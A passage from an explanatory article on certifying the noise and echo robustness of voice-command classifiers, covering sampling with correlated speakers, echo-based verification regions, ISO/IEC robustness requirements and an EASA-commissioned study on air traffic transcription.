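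These calculations assume independent recordings, but recordings of the same speaker tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the 100 recordings came from 20 speakers with five each, and the correlation between recordings of the same speaker was 0.3. The sample would give about as much information as 45 independent recordings, and the interval would widen to roughly 31% to 61%.

Which recordings are sampled matters as much as how many. An interval estimated from Speech Commands applies only to similar clips, so it does not cover commands spoken in a kitchen with a fan running. A manufacturer could instead record many people in the rooms where the device will operate, at realistic distances, and save the audio exactly as it enters the classifier. A random sample of these recordings would reflect variation in room echo, microphones, compression and speaking rate, and certifying the sampled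 recordings would account for added noise. The results would support a claim such as "for at least 90% of commands spoken under these conditions, no noise below −80 dB added at the classifier's input changes the answer". The claim would need new evidence if the device or its surroundings changed.

### Regions that describe a room

Another way to cover physical changes is to define a region that contains them. ISO/IEC gives the example of proving that an image keeps its label under every rotation of up to five degrees. For audio, an equivalent region could allow echoes with a range of strengths:

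*x′_i = x_i + a_1·x_(i−k_1) + … + a_m·x_(i−k_m).*

Here the delays *k* are fixed and each strength *a* can vary within an interval. Every altered sample is a linear function of the strengths, so the first preprocessing matrix introduces no loss. Ten echoes give ten unknowns, compared with 16,000 for independent noise in a one-second clip. Halving each interval produces a manageable 1,024 smaller regions.

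Echoes are difficult to verify against because they can change the features so much. For a steady tone, an echo at half the amplitude can reduce the energy to a quarter of its original value or raise it to 2.25 times that value. The log-mel feature then falls by up to 1.39 or rises by up to 0.81. If the echoes' strengths add up to 1, they can cancel the tone completely, and the logarithm again has no useful lower bound. A verifier would probably need to split the problem into many small pieces, or it would need a floor in the preprocessing or a network trained to make such proofs easier.

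Letting the echo delays vary would take more work because each delay is a whole number of samples. A verifier could try each combination of delays separately, as with positions of the sliding window, but the number of combinations grows quickly as echoes are added. Speaking rate has only one parameter if the whole recording stretches evenly. Real speakers lengthen some sounds more than others, so a region defined by that parameter would miss many ways of saying "stop" slowly.

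### Standards and aviation guidance

ISO/IEC's standard provides a methodology for using formal proofs rather than a test specific to voice control. It requires developers to use clearly defined attributes to describe the domain, which is the inputs a network is meant to handle. It also recommends that the robustness specification set bounds on these attributes, and gives the amplitude of an audio signal as one example. To prove that a network keeps performing well on noisy inputs, developers have to state a stability property. The criterion for checking it has to specify at least the input range, the output range and the property itself.

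By these rules, a claim of "certified at −80 dB" must also specify the recordings, where in the program the noise enters and which output must stay the same. The standard also requires comparisons between networks to use the same task, domain and objective, which rules out comparing smoothing on 12 classes with PROVER on 35 words. Certifying 100 recordings would not establish stability throughout a domain of spoken commands, because the certificates cover only small regions around those recordings.

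EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has published guidance for machine-learning applications that includes "learning assurance", a structured process for building and checking a trained model. It also commissioned a study of how developers could meet the guidance. *MLEAP*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, describes the results, which do not represent EASA's official position. One of the study's three test cases is a system that transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions, with a target word error rate of 10% regardless of background noise, accent and speaking rate.

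That target addresses much of the variation that a small additive region leaves out, but it is an average, so it can hide a dangerous error. A ten-word instruction with one wrong word meets the target even if the wrong word changes the altitude. According to Galibert and colleagues, EASA's idea of robustness includes unusual inputs and, in some cases, adversarial ones. They find that most of the properties current methods can verify are local, and they recommend combining formal, statistical and empirical tests. For a spoken command, that would mean proofs for small digital changes, random sampling of ordinary speakers and rooms, and field trials of the complete device.
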